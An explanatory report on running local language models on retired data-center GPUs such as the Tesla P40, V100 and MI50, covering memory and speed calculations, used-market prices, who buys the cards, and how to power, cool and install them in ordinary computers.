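# Running Local AI on Retired Data-Center GPUs: Hobbyists, University Labs and Small Companies

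## What retired data-center GPUs are and who uses them

A retired data-center GPU is a server graphics processor that still works but that its first owner sold after buying something newer. Examples include Nvidia's Tesla P40 and V100 and AMD's MI50. Hobbyists, university groups and small companies buy these cards, often for less than a tenth of the launch price, to run AI language models. This is one form of local AI, which runs on hardware the user owns or controls, without sending text to an outside service.

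Retired GPUs let people run AI models without an outside service, which matters for AI governance. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, and a cloud firm can report unusually large training runs. None of these checks apply when people use their own cards. How much oversight this removes depends on what the old cards can do and whether their owners could have run the same models on a gaming card or a laptop.

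### What a GPU does for a language model

To a computer, a language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. The models that people run at home have from a few billion to more than a hundred billion parameters. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the computer does a series of multiplications and additions with the parameters. A GPU suits this work because it can do thousands of multiplications at once, which GPUs were first designed to do for drawing 3D scenes.

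Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two stages. In the first, prefill, the GPU reads the whole prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, so prefill speed depends on how fast it does arithmetic. In the second, decode, the GPU writes the answer one token at a time, and it has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. For a single user, decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the GPU can read per second. The model fits on the card only if the GPU's memory, called VRAM, is large enough.

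A model with 27 billion parameters occupies 54 GB at the precision developers usually publish, which is 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A V100 has only 16 or 32 GB of memory, so users typically quantize the model, storing each parameter in fewer bits at some loss of quality. At four bits, the model shrinks to about 13.5 GB and fits on a 32 GB card with room for a long conversation. The card must read all the parameters to generate each token, and the V100 reads about 900 GB per second, which limits one user to at most 67 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower. According to TWiT's *Affordable AI* (2026), a podcast summary that its publisher labels AI-generated and human-reviewed, technology reviewer Lon Seidman gets 30 to 46 tokens per second from a 32 GB V100 with models of roughly this size. Mixture-of-experts models need memory for all their parameters but use only some of them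 for each token, so the card reads much less data per token and the speed limit is higher.

All of this requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download for open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. An owner can also fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on new data, such as a laboratory's own records. Fine-tuning takes more memory than inference because the GPU has to store the corrections it is making as well as the model itself.

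Better open-weight models have made old hardware more useful than it was when it left the data center. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the best open-weight model that would run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed the same over that period. A V100 has far less memory than that laptop, but smaller models have improved too. In *Wrangling Datacenter GPUs Into A Desktop*, Cockfield (2026) describes a hobbyist named Andrew who designed a board that holds two V100s and ran Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 35B on them. Cockfield found the results surprisingly capable, though below the best online models.

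### Why data centers replace cards that still work

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster that researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and the company Quettaflop AI built entirely from second-hand parts. They ran its V100s for a year, and one GPU failed. They had stress-tested the cards beforehand and thrown out the weak ones, so a buyer who skips that step would probably see more failures. Even so, cards like these were hardly worn out when their first owners retired them.

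Data centers retire working cards because newer ones would make better use of the space and power. In the same team's tests with a small model and long prompts, a single Nvidia B200 processed as many tokens per second as about 36 V100s, enough to fill four and a half of the team's servers, and used less than a third of the electricity per token. For a firm that sells computing around the clock and cannot easily get more power, replacing old cards can be profitable even though they are already paid for. Microsoft similarly tells its Azure cloud customers that jobs finish sooner on newer GPUs and that this lowers the total cost in most cases.

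It is less clear how long the first owner keeps a card. Cao and colleagues put the usual period at around three years, in line with the warranty, but Azure's retirement dates suggest a longer one. Microsoft launched its oldest GPU machines in 2016, and its notice *Migrate your ND series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* gave P40 users a year longer than the company had first planned. For one line of machines using the V100, a 2017 chip, Microsoft set a general end date of 30 September 2025, with extensions to June 2026 in a few regions. Shekhar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote that the company had announced no retirement for the A100, which came out in 2020. These dates mark the end of a rental product, and individual servers may have been added late or removed early. Three years may be accurate for some operators, but it looks too short as a general rule.

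Retirement explains the supply of these cards, but they are also cheap in large part because they are awkward to use outside a server. They generally have no socket for a monitor. Most also have no fan, because the server's fans cool them, so a home buyer has to attach one. Many V100s come as SXM2 modules, which plug into a special server board and don't fit an ordinary motherboard. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* reports prices of about $100 for a 16 GB module, another $100 for an adapter, and $1,000 or more for the same card with a standard PCIe connector. Readers replied that they had seen the PCIe card for $300 to $350, so the discount for SXM2 modules may be shrinking.

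Prices fall further when the vendor ends support, since buyers can't count on new drivers for an old generation. Nvidia shipped more than three million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone, and Cao and colleagues describe the used market as having excess supply. By their figures, a 16 GB V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026 when bought in bulk.

According to Seidman's summary, an older server GPU draws 250 to 350 watts under load, so an hour of steady use takes about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents in most places. A private owner who uses a model for an hour a day can therefore afford a level of inefficiency that a cloud provider could not.

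### The main cards and their route to the buyer

Nvidia introduced the P40 and the P100 in 2016. Microsoft offered the P100 in Azure as a flagship for training AI models, and the P40 as a midrange card good at large-batch inference. The P40 later became the hobbyists' favorite, mainly because it has 24 GB of memory. Hardware Corner's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Shakeup* (2025) reports that demand had raised the P40's price from a low of $100 to between $350 and $450 by March 2025.

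The V100 followed in 2017, and AI researchers ran much of their heaviest computation on it for several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counts 68 notable models trained on it, second only to the A100 with 85. AMD released the MI50 and MI60 in late 2018 for machine learning and scientific computing. The A100, from 2020, is the newest of these cards to reach the used market in quantity, and it still costs far more than the others.

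Retired GPUs usually pass through several sellers between the data center and the private buyer. Specialist resellers take equipment by the rack. In October 2026, one of them, Core 4 Solutions, listed 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is about $6,200 per GPU, including the servers. Core 4's own site lists a smaller lot of 240 A100s in three racks, with a fourth rack for cooling.

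Brokers match sellers with large buyers. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for GPU capacity, opened a service for used A100s and H100s in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), its customers include AI startups, cloud providers and other enterprises, who request hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Many A100s may therefore move from one data center to another before hobbyists can buy them.

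Private buyers get single cards from parts dealers and online marketplaces. In Lon.TV's *The Cheapest 32GB Nvidia GPU You Can Buy for Local AI*, Seidman says he bought his V100, which had been pulled from a server, from Server Parts Deals, a dealer that also sells on Amazon. China is another source. Hardware Corner found Chinese sellers offering A100s on eBay, and *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible*, an unverified guide for home builders, lists eBay and the Chinese marketplace Taobao as places to buy 16 GB V100s. The guide is weak evidence by itself, but its price range of $56 to $99 in early 2026 agrees with what Cao and colleagues found. The number of cards sold through each channel is unknown.

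### Who buys them

Hobbyists usually mention privacy first, then the absence of monthly fees and the pleasure of learning how the system works. Seidman's machine tracks his email, tasks and projects, and can answer questions about a year and a half of school board transcripts, all without sending the material to anyone. TWiT estimates that such a setup costs $1,500 to $2,000. In *Ask HN*, a 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News, a developer with three years' experience of private AI systems doubts that running AI locally saves money, because cloud services use their hardware more fully and, for now, sell below cost.

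University groups want more computing than their budgets allow. The Cambridge and Oxford cluster cost around $32,000 in 2024, including switches and servers, which was about the list price of one new H100. Some groups could afford that without applying for an equipment grant, but very few could afford the $600,000 that Cao and colleagues give for a new server with eight B200s. Cao and colleagues also report that some organizations waited more than six to twelve months for new GPUs during recent shortages, and that export restrictions limit supply in some regions. Used GPUs are available immediately and are less subject to those controls. However, someone in the group has to diagnose and repair machines that the manufacturer no longer supports. One well-documented cluster does not show how common this is among universities.

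A small company such as a clinic or a law office may be unwilling, or not allowed, to send client files to an outside service, and a used card lets it try a local model without much capital. Actual cases are hard to find. The developer in the Hacker News thread could not say who used local AI or how large the market was, and kept meeting more people researching it than people who had deployed it.

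Figures on the wider community measure interest better than use. The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM* listed roughly 279,000 members for that Reddit forum, about 182,000 of whom had joined in the previous year. An older forum, r/LocalLLaMA, has more than 500,000 members, according to TokenFeed, a small news site. Many people must belong to both, and anyone can join without owning the hardware.

The best information on what people own comes from Hugging Face, where users can list their hardware to find models that will run on it. In its ranking of the 100 most common setups, data-center and professional GPUs account for 10,792 users, or about 7.7% of the reports. More users, 16,639, list a computer with an Apple M4 chip. The 10,792 figure is a poor measure of retired cards because the category includes not only the V100 but also the H100 and workstation cards that are still on sale, and 1,241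 of the users own Nvidia's new GB10 desktop system. The P40, P100, MI50 and MI60 do not appear in the category.

However, Hugging Face thinks it undercounts data-center GPUs, because researchers seldom list a shared cluster on a personal profile. The digest site traeai adds that the top 100 setups cover only 47% of the 297,135 users who reported hardware, so an unusual card could easily be missing from that list. Users also don't have to say whether a card was new or used. There is therefore no reliable count of the people who run local AI on retired cards. Sales figures, if anyone published them, would not provide one either, because not every buyer uses the card for AI. One Hackaday reader bought a used V100 and an adapter so that some nieces could play Minecraft over a remote desktop.

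## Choosing a card for a given model

A buyer can largely choose a card by doing two short calculations. One shows whether the model fits in the card's memory, and the other gives the highest speed at which the card could generate an answer for one user. Both use only figures that the model's developer and the card's maker publish, so the buyer can do them before buying anything.

### Will the model fit?

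The parameters usually take up most of the memory:

Parameter memory (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 GB at eight bits per parameter, or half that at four. Real files are somewhat larger, because most quantization formats add a scaling factor for each small block of parameters and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. A 19 GB file of the same model uses about 5.6 bits per parameter and loses less quality than a four-bit one.

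The attention cache comes on top of this. As a model reads a conversation, it saves two sets of numbers for each token, the keys and the values, and uses them again whenever it produces a new token. The size of the cache is:

Cache (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

Layers are the stages that each token passes through. Key-value heads are parallel parts of a layer with their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Developers list the number of layers, the number of key-value heads and the head size in the model's configuration file. With 64 layers, eight heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, the cache grows by 262,144 bytes per token, or 8.6 GB for a conversation of 32,768 tokens. Storing each number in eight bits halves the size of the cache.

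The program that runs the model also needs working space, often 1 or 2 GB. A 19 GB file with the full 8.6 GB cache would fit on a 32 GB card but not on the 24 GB P40, which would have room for a cache of roughly 15,000 tokens.

Cache size varies greatly between models. In *llama.cpp Performance testing (WIP)*, Gaessler, a developer of the widely used llama.cpp program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, reports memory use for the first generation of LLaMA models. A 33-billion-parameter model in a four-bit format took 24.3 GB with only 2,048 tokens of context, although its parameters account for less than 19 GB. Newer models need less memory for the cache. Lon.TV fitted Qwen 3.8 27B and a context of more than 96,000 tokens on a 32 GB V100. At the rate in the earlier example, a cache of that length would take 25 GB alone, so either this model stores much less data per token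 or the program compressed the cache. A buyer who plans to work with long documents should look up the model's own figures.

### How fast could it write?

For each token, the card has to read the cache as well as the parameters, so the ceiling on decode speed is:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so in a short conversation the card reads about the whole file for each token. With the 19 GB file, a P40, which reads 347 GB per second, can generate at most about 18 tokens per second. The limit is about 47 on a V100 (900 GB per second) and 54 on an MI50 (about 1,024 GB per second).

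The last two figures apply only to the 32 GB versions. The 16 GB V100, the 16 GB MI50 and the P100 cannot hold the file alone. The owner could leave part of the model in the computer's main memory, but Gaessler warns that this makes it significantly slower. Two 16 GB cards could hold the file between them, but in the simplest arrangement each card holds half the layers and the two work in turn, so the ceiling on writing speed doesn't rise. In *AMD Radeon Instinct MI50-32GB* (wtarreau, 2025), a programmer reports that adding a second MI50 made the processing of long prompts almost twice as fast but did not change the writing speed.

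The maximum speed falls as the conversation grows. With the 8.6 GB cache from the earlier example, a V100 would have to read 27.6 GB per token, which lowers its maximum from 47 tokens per second to 33. Lon.TV's card slowed from 45 tokens per second to between 24 and 30 when the context was 80% full.

Cards can also run well below the speed their bandwidth allows. In wtarreau's tests, one MI50 generated 20 to 25 tokens per second with a dense 33-billion-parameter model, less than half of that limit. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling cards out than for predicting speed.

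Dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the model file can also show when a reported speed isn't for generating one answer a token at a time. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) reports 285 tokens per second with Qwen 3.8 27B. Four V100s reading in perfect parallel could manage 3,600 GB per second, or 267 tokens per second with a 13.5 GB four-bit file. The machine could exceed that speed only by answering several requests together or by using speculative decoding, in which it guesses a few tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. One person waiting for one answer might see a much lower speed.

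### How mixture-of-experts models change the sum

For a mixture-of-experts model, the memory formula uses all the parameters, while the speed formula uses only the active ones. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters and activates about 4 billion of them. At 5.6 bits per parameter, it needs about 18 GB of memory, nearly as much as the dense example, but the card reads only 2.8 GB per token. This raises the upper limit on speed to about 124 tokens per second on a P40 and 321 on a V100.

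Actual gains are smaller. Lon.TV's V100 generated just over 90 tokens per second with this model, about twice its speed with the dense one. When the card has so little to read, other work, such as selecting the experts and starting each step of the calculation, takes up more of the time.

These models still change which card is the better purchase. A P40 may be too slow for comfortable use with a dense model, which is a good reason to pay for faster memory. With a mixture-of-experts model, the P40's bandwidth is much less of a problem and its 24 GB matters more. The same is true when a large mixture-of-experts model is spread over several cheap cards. On two MI50s with a total of 64 GB, wtarreau ran a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, at about 20 tokens per second. The model fitted only because its file used fewer than two bits per parameter, which usually damages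 quality badly.

### The cards compared

Manufacturers' documents are the safest source for specifications, since sellers and price guides often copy them wrongly. The P40 figures come from NVIDIA's *Tesla P40 GPU Accelerator* (2016), and the V100 figures come from an NVIDIA datasheet (2018). For the MI50, AMD's *Instinct™ MI50 Drivers and Downloads* covers the 16 GB version and rounds the bandwidth to 1 TB per second. The memory is 4,096 bits wide and transfers data twice per cycle at 1 GHz, so the exact figure is 1,024 GB per second. The bandwidth of the 80 GB A100 comes from a footnote by AMD in the datasheet for a later product, and the bandwidth of the 40 GB version comes from Hardware Corner.

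| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Usable number formats | Matrix units | Rated power | Recent price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | 24 GB | 347 GB/s | 32-bit, 8-bit integer; 16-bit very slow | No | 250 W | $285 (May 2026) |
| P100 PCIe | 16 GB | 732 GB/s | 32-bit, 16-bit | No | 250 W | $148 (May 2026) |
| V100 16 GB | 16 GB | 900 GB/s | 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit integer | Yes | 250 W PCIe, 300 W SXM2 | Under $140, SXM2 module only (July 2026) |
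| V100 32 GB | 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit integer | Yes | 250 W PCIe, 300 W SXM2 | $700–719 (September 2026) |
| MI50 16 GB | 16 GB | 1,024 GB/s | 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit integer | No | 300 W | About $100 (December 2025) |
| MI50 32 GB | 32 GB | 1,024 GB/s | 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit integer | No | 300 W | €380–450 (December 2025) |
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | 1,555 or 2,039 GB/s | All of these and bfloat16 | Yes | 250–400 W, by version | $1,900 for 40 GB (March 2026) |

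Two of these cards have variants that are easy to confuse with them. NVIDIA also made a 12 GB P100, whose memory is a quarter slower at 549 GB per second. The V100S, a later version of the V100, is a better find. NVIDIA lists it with 32 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 1,134 GB per second and a power rating of 250 watts.

### What the missing features cost

Arithmetic limits prefill speed, so bandwidth is a poor guide to it. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter in use, so a dense 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per prompt token. Makers state a card's arithmetic rate in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of operations per second. Dividing that rate by the number of operations per token gives a rough ceiling on prefill speed.

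Among the cheap cards, the V100 processes documents fastest because it has 640 tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. They give the PCIe version 112 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 14 from its ordinary 32-bit circuits. At 112 TFLOPS, it could process a 10,000-token document in about five seconds. The MI50 has no such circuits and reaches 26.5 TFLOPS, so it would take about 20 seconds. A P100 would take 29 seconds, and a P40, using 32-bit arithmetic, would take 46. These are all best-case times, and real software is slower.

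The P40 is also very slow at 16-bit arithmetic (half precision), which most AI software uses by default. A specification database, HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Tesla P40 Specs*, lists its half-precision rate as 0.18 TFLOPS, about one sixty-fifth of its 32-bit rate. Software that used only half precision would take about 50 minutes to process the same document. The card remains usable because programs can avoid that format. According to NVIDIA's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center*, the P40 has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the results in a single step, for a peak of 47 trillion operations per second. Gaessler notes that such instructions make quantized models more efficient to run. A P40 buyer therefore depends on programs like llama.cpp that have code for these instructions, and can expect trouble with most others.

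The V100, like the P40, P100 and MI50, does not support bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which developers publish many models. Bfloat16 can represent numbers as large as the 32-bit format can, with less precision. The V100's 16-bit format is more precise than bfloat16 but only goes up to 65,504. Converting a bfloat16 model to this format usually works for inference, but a calculation that produces a larger number overflows and can spoil the output. Using 32-bit arithmetic avoids this problem but takes twice the memory and does not use the tensor cores. The lack of bfloat16 matters more for fine-tuning than for running a quantized model.

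The MI50's lack of matrix units shows in wtarreau's comparison with the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. With a small model, the MI50 generated text at 68% of the 3090's speed but processed prompts at only 23%. The MI50 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the 3090, so its slower text generation is probably due to less polished software. Better software could narrow that gap, but the MI50 would still lack the matrix units that speed up prompt processing.

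Someone who types short questions will hardly notice slow prefill. But someone who has a model summarize reports, or runs a coding assistant that rereads many files, may wait longer for the model to process the prompt than to generate the answer. Generating images and video also takes a lot of arithmetic, and even the V100 is slow at it. Lon.TV's V100 took three and a half minutes to generate a five-second clip that a new Intel card finished in under a minute and a half.

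### How prices have moved

Retired cards can rise in price as they age. GPUDojo's *What the AI Boom Did to Used GPU Prices* estimates that the P40 sold for $100 to $150 before 2022 and for $400 to $500 at its peak, after ChatGPT's release led many people to try running models at home. *Building a personal, private AI computer on a budget* reports that one buyer paid €660 for a pair. Between March and May 2026, listings ranged from $269 to $368, according to GPUDojo's *NVIDIA Tesla P40*. GPUDojo earns commission on sales and its older figures are estimates, but Hardware Corner's prices for 2025 show a similar rise from a low of $100.

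By May 2026, the P100's price had dropped to $148, below GPUDojo's estimate of its price before the boom. The card has less memory than the P40, and GPUDojo thinks supply from data centers has kept up with demand. The price of the 32 GB MI50 rose within a few weeks in late 2025. The first one cost wtarreau about $250, and by the time he looked for a second, most sellers were asking €380 to €450.

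The 16 GB V100 fell furthest. Cao and colleagues paid $215 per card in May 2024 and $170 that July, about three times the bulk price of March 2026. They describe the decline with a formula, in which P₀ is the launch price and t the card's age in months:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

For the V100, P₀ is $10,000, τ is 48.3 months and β is 2.43. Because β is greater than one, the card loses value faster as it ages. The curve fits the listings the team collected almost perfectly, but it predicts what a buyer pays poorly. It gives about $715 for May 2024, more than three times what the team paid that month. For July 2026 it gives about $38, but that month Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast adds Nvidia Tesla V100 as loud as a lawnmower* reported single SXM2 modules on eBay for just under $140, plus about $66 for an adapter. The markup on single cards explains part of the difference, but those listings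 don't suggest that prices were still falling as the formula predicts.

The 32 GB V100 costs well over twice as much as a 16 GB card bought in bulk, because it can hold models that the smaller card can't. Hardware Corner put the PCIe version at $1,300 in March 2025. By September 2026 the price had fallen to $700–719, according to TWiT. A month later, Rockweew (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Tesla V100 de 2017 volta com força na IA* that it had risen by $200, and attributed the increase to demand for local AI.

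A shortage of memory chips has probably added to this. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) linked the high prices of new graphics cards to the rising cost of their memory. Prices then rose further. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found a 35% increase in three months. Used card prices rose more slowly. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) tracked prices for six weeks and found increases of 27% for two popular gaming models but a much smaller increase overall.

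When new cards become expensive, buyers turn to old ones with plenty of memory. Amir (2026) called a 2017 server GPU a "memory-shortage bargain" in *You can grab an AI mini PC housing an Nvidia Tesla GPU*, a deals article about a $699 computer with 16 GB of GPU memory. The available figures can't separate the effect of the shortage from that of growing interest in local AI. Most prices in the table predate the sharpest increases, so a buyer at the end of 2026 will probably pay more for a P40, P100 or MI50.

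A100 prices are the least certain. Cao and colleagues give $1,900 for the 40 GB version in one place and $5,800 for "1 A100" in another. The higher price may be for the 80 GB version, which they use elsewhere in their hardware comparison, but they don't say so.

### Gaming cards and other alternatives

The strongest competitor is a used RTX 3090. It has 24 GB of memory and reads 936 GB per second, so it can generate at most 49 tokens per second with the 19 GB file, practically the same as a V100. It also has matrix units that support bfloat16, its own fans and a monitor port. Local AI Master's *RTX 3090 for Local AI (2026)* gave a price range of $700 to $1,000 in June 2026, while GPUDojo listed the card at $1,450 in May. At the lower end of that range, the 3090 costs about as much as a 32 GB V100, and the buyer gives up 8 GB of memory for a card that is faster at prefill and much easier to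 install. At $1,450, the V100 is clearly the cheaper way to run a model of this size.

The RTX 5060 Ti, a new 16 GB card, cost $499 to $589 in June 2026, according to *$200 Modded Tesla V100 for Local AI in 2026* (2026), compared with $200 to $270 for a 16 GB V100 with its adapter. The new card reads only 448 GB per second from memory, which limits it to 34 tokens per second with a 13 GB model file, compared with 69 for the V100. But it draws at most 180 watts, compared with the V100's 300, and works with current software. For someone who wants one computer for games, images and occasional AI, the new card may be worth the extra $300 or so.

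New cards with 32 GB are harder to justify. A new Intel card with that much memory costs $1,300, about twice what Lon.TV paid for a V100 with the same amount. Nvidia's 32 GB gaming card, the RTX 5090, had disappeared from US online retailers by September 2026, and third-party sellers were asking as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Apple's desktops are another option, because their GPU can use all of a large main memory. Downing (2026), in *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second*, compares a $1,042 machine with three V100s to a $5,399 Mac Studio. The Mac was slightly faster with short contexts, but the V100s were faster once the context reached about 64,000 tokens.

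### Which card suits which job

For one person running a dense model of about 27 to 32 billion parameters, the 32 GB V100 is the best choice among the retired cards. It has room for a good-quality version of the model and a long conversation, and its tensor cores process long prompts in a tolerable time. At $900 or more, though, a buyer should check the local price of a 3090 first. The P40 can do the same job for much less money if the owner accepts slow answers. It is better suited to a mixture-of-experts model that fits in 24 GB.

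A beginner with about $200 can start with a 16 GB V100 and an adapter, and run models with files up to about 13 GB. The P100 is cheaper and plugs straight into an ordinary motherboard, but its prefill is several times slower.

The 32 GB MI50 suits someone who wants as much memory as possible for the money, mainly to run large mixture-of-experts models with short prompts, and who doesn't mind working on the software. It is a poor choice for coding assistants and long documents. The MI50 was a bargain at its original price of $250, but when it costs €450, the V100's better prefill and software support may be worth the difference in price.

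For people who mainly want to fine-tune models, a card with bfloat16 is the better choice, which in practice means a 3090 or, with a larger budget, an A100. The A100 also suits a small office where several people use the model at once, because it has enough memory to hold several conversations and enough computing power to process them together. A single user running a 27-billion-parameter model would leave most of that capacity unused.

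## Making a server card work in an ordinary computer

In a data center, the server supplies a GPU with a socket, power and steady airflow. A buyer who puts the card in an ordinary computer has to provide all three and find software that still runs on it. Finding software has become the harder part since 2025, because Nvidia and AMD have both stopped developing software for the cheapest generations.

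Oscar Molnar, a hobbyist, ran into most of these problems in 2026. His gaming computer had an RTX 4080 with 16 GB of memory, too little for the 19 GB model file he wanted to use. He added a 16 GB V100 for about £150 and an adapter for about £50, and split the model between the two cards. *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop* (Cockfield, 2026) put the total at around £200.

*Building a personal, private AI computer on a budget* describes an HP Z440 workstation fitted with two P40s. The cards cost €660, and although the P40 needs no adapter, other parts added about €390.

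### The socket

The P40, the MI50 and the PCIe versions of the P100 and V100 plug into the long x16 slot of an ordinary motherboard. The usual difficulty is space, because each card is two slots wide and a fan on the end adds several centimeters to its length. The two P40s filled both long slots in the HP workstation, and the fans the seller included did not fit in the case.

An SXM2 module has its connectors on the underside and presses flat onto a board. A single-card adapter has the SXM2 socket on one side and a PCIe edge connector on the other. Nvidia neither makes nor supports these adapters. *V100MAXXING*, an anonymous guide last updated in March 2025, reports prices of $150 from a private seller and over $300 on eBay. Molnar's £50 adapter was much cheaper. The guide advises checking whether the price includes a heatsink and fan or just the board.

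Someone who wants four V100s can buy a used server built for them. The guide covers two Gigabyte models, the T180-G20 at about $985 and the T181-G20 at about $1,200, both without processors, memory, GPUs or a power supply. The cards in these servers communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, which single-card adapters do not provide. The guide's author owns the T180-G20 but recommends the T181-G20, because the T180-G20 has almost no surviving documentation and its firmware dates from 2017. Both servers are 21 inches wide, to fit a rack standard that Meta uses, and the author could not find a rack for one.

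A badly seated module is the most common fault at this stage. The computer starts, but the card does not appear in nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring tool. In the server described in the guide, one of the four V100s was missing from nvidia-smi, and one side of its heatsink could be lifted by hand. Removing and refitting the module and heatsink solved the problem. Fans that stayed at full speed after start-up were another sign of a loose card in that server.

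The guide also warns that cheap A100s in SXM2 form, which come from self-driving car computers, may not work in a V100 server and could damage its board.

### Power

The P40 and the PCIe versions of the P100 and V100 take the eight-pin plug that normally powers a processor. The eight-pin graphics plug used for gaming cards looks similar, but its positive and ground wires are on opposite sides, so forcing it in can cause a short circuit. Most buyers need a converter cable that joins two graphics plugs into one processor plug. The SXM2 adapters in the guide take two graphics plugs directly.

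The HP workstation's 700-watt power supply might have been powerful enough for two P40s, but it lacked the right connectors. The supply also had an unusual shape, and the motherboard had a non-standard power socket. The builder bought an 850-watt supply for €135 and an adapter cable for €40, and fixed the new supply in place with two screw holes that happened to line up. A standard desktop computer would have avoided most of these problems.

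An inadequate power supply often causes problems only under load. *V100MAXXING* describes running four V100s from a single 1,200-watt supply, with one card that stopped responding during training. Programs stalled, and nvidia-smi could not find the device. It's easy to mistake these symptoms for a broken card. Limiting each card to 150 watts did not fully prevent the problem, because a card can briefly exceed its limit before it slows down.

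That server needed up to about 1,500 watts at 12 volts, or 125 amps, through wiring the owner had cut and crimped by hand. The author calls the method "a bit sketchy" and mentions reports of burnt connectors. A machine with a complete power supply is a better choice for people without electrical experience.

A power limit is still useful, since it reduces heat and barely slows text generation for a single user. The P40 builder lowered the limit from 250 watts to 140 and lost between 1% and 8% of the speed, depending on the model. The arithmetic units don't need full power while generating text, but a limit would probably slow the processing of long prompts more. Even without a limit, Molnar never saw his V100 draw more than about 150 watts, half its rating.

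### Air for a card with no fan

A server card's casing channels air from one end to the other. In a desktop, the owner attaches a fan to one end with a plastic duct called a shroud, which many small sellers 3D-print. Without this airflow, the card overheats within minutes of starting work. It first lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, which noticeably slows the work, and then shuts down.

A fan alone may not be enough. The P40 builder bought two kits with 40 mm fans that fitted the case, but the cards still reached 90°C. Capping the power made no visible difference to the temperature. The cause was a case fan just in front of the cards, which wasn't spinning because the rest of the computer was cool. Raising its minimum speed in the motherboard settings lowered the temperature but increased the noise. The builder aimed for the low 70s, a guess based on other owners' opinions. The 47°C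 in Nvidia's documentation is the temperature of the air around the card, not the chip.

The fan on Molnar's adapter cooled the V100 easily but ran at full speed all the time. He measured the noise at 82 decibels, which Cockfield compares to a lawnmower. Neither nvidia-smi nor a Windows tuning program could slow the fan down, because it had no data connection to the computer. Molnar guessed that its plug was wired in the same order as an ordinary case fan's, and tested this by touching a 9-volt battery to the two power pins. The fan turned, much more quietly than at its usual 12 volts.

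He then connected the plug's other two pins, which report the fan's speed and receive the pulses that control it, to a spare fan socket on the motherboard. The plug's pins are 2.0 mm apart and the socket's are 2.54 mm apart, so he needed a converter cable, which cost about £2. At 10% speed, the fan was barely audible and kept the card below 50°C under full load. A fixed speed suits one card drawing 150 watts, but a card training a model all night at 300 watts would need more air. The motherboard can't measure the GPU's temperature, so the owner would have to set a higher speed or run a small program that adjusts the fan using nvidia-smi's readings.

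The four-card servers are harder to quiet. The guide's author found no way to control their fans directly, but limiting each card to 150 watts kept the servers only slightly louder than at idle and slowed training negligibly. The author still recommends putting such a server in its own room.

### Motherboard settings

The processor reaches a card's memory through a range of addresses that the motherboard reserves when the computer starts. Gaming cards traditionally used a 256 MB range. A server card may need a range as large as its whole memory, which does not fit in the first 4 GB of addresses, where older motherboards place every device. A setting usually called "Above 4G Decoding" lets the motherboard use higher addresses. On some boards, the owner must also turn off the compatibility mode for old operating systems.

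If the setting is off, the computer may stop before it shows a picture. It may also start normally and list the card among its hardware, but the driver finds no usable GPU. Windows then reports error code 12, which means the device could not get enough resources. Some older consumer motherboards don't have the setting at all, so a buyer should check for it before ordering a card.

The lack of a monitor socket causes trouble on some computers. The HP workstation would not start without a card that could produce a picture, so its owner bought a GT 1030 for €109 just for that purpose. The card needed a short connector because the P40s occupied both long slots. Molnar avoided this expense because his RTX 4080 drives the monitor.

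Molnar's computer sometimes fails to detect the V100 after a warm reboot, in which the operating system restarts but the motherboard keeps its power. He has not fixed the fault, but he suspects the way the motherboard detects devices in that slot. Switching the computer off for a few seconds always brings the card back. Until then, the model server keeps crashing and restarting, because the 19 GB file does not fit on the RTX 4080 alone. This is a small nuisance at home, but it could mean a trip after every system update for someone who manages the machine from another building.

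### Testing before the return period ends

A used card may work for a few minutes and then fail under sustained load, so the buyer should test it before the return period ends. The buyer should first install a driver that supports the card, since a newer one can make a working card appear faulty. The nvidia-smi tool then shows whether the card's name and memory size match the listing. For most of these cards, it also shows how many memory errors the card has recorded. A few corrected errors are not a serious concern in an old card, but uncorrected errors are a reason to return it.

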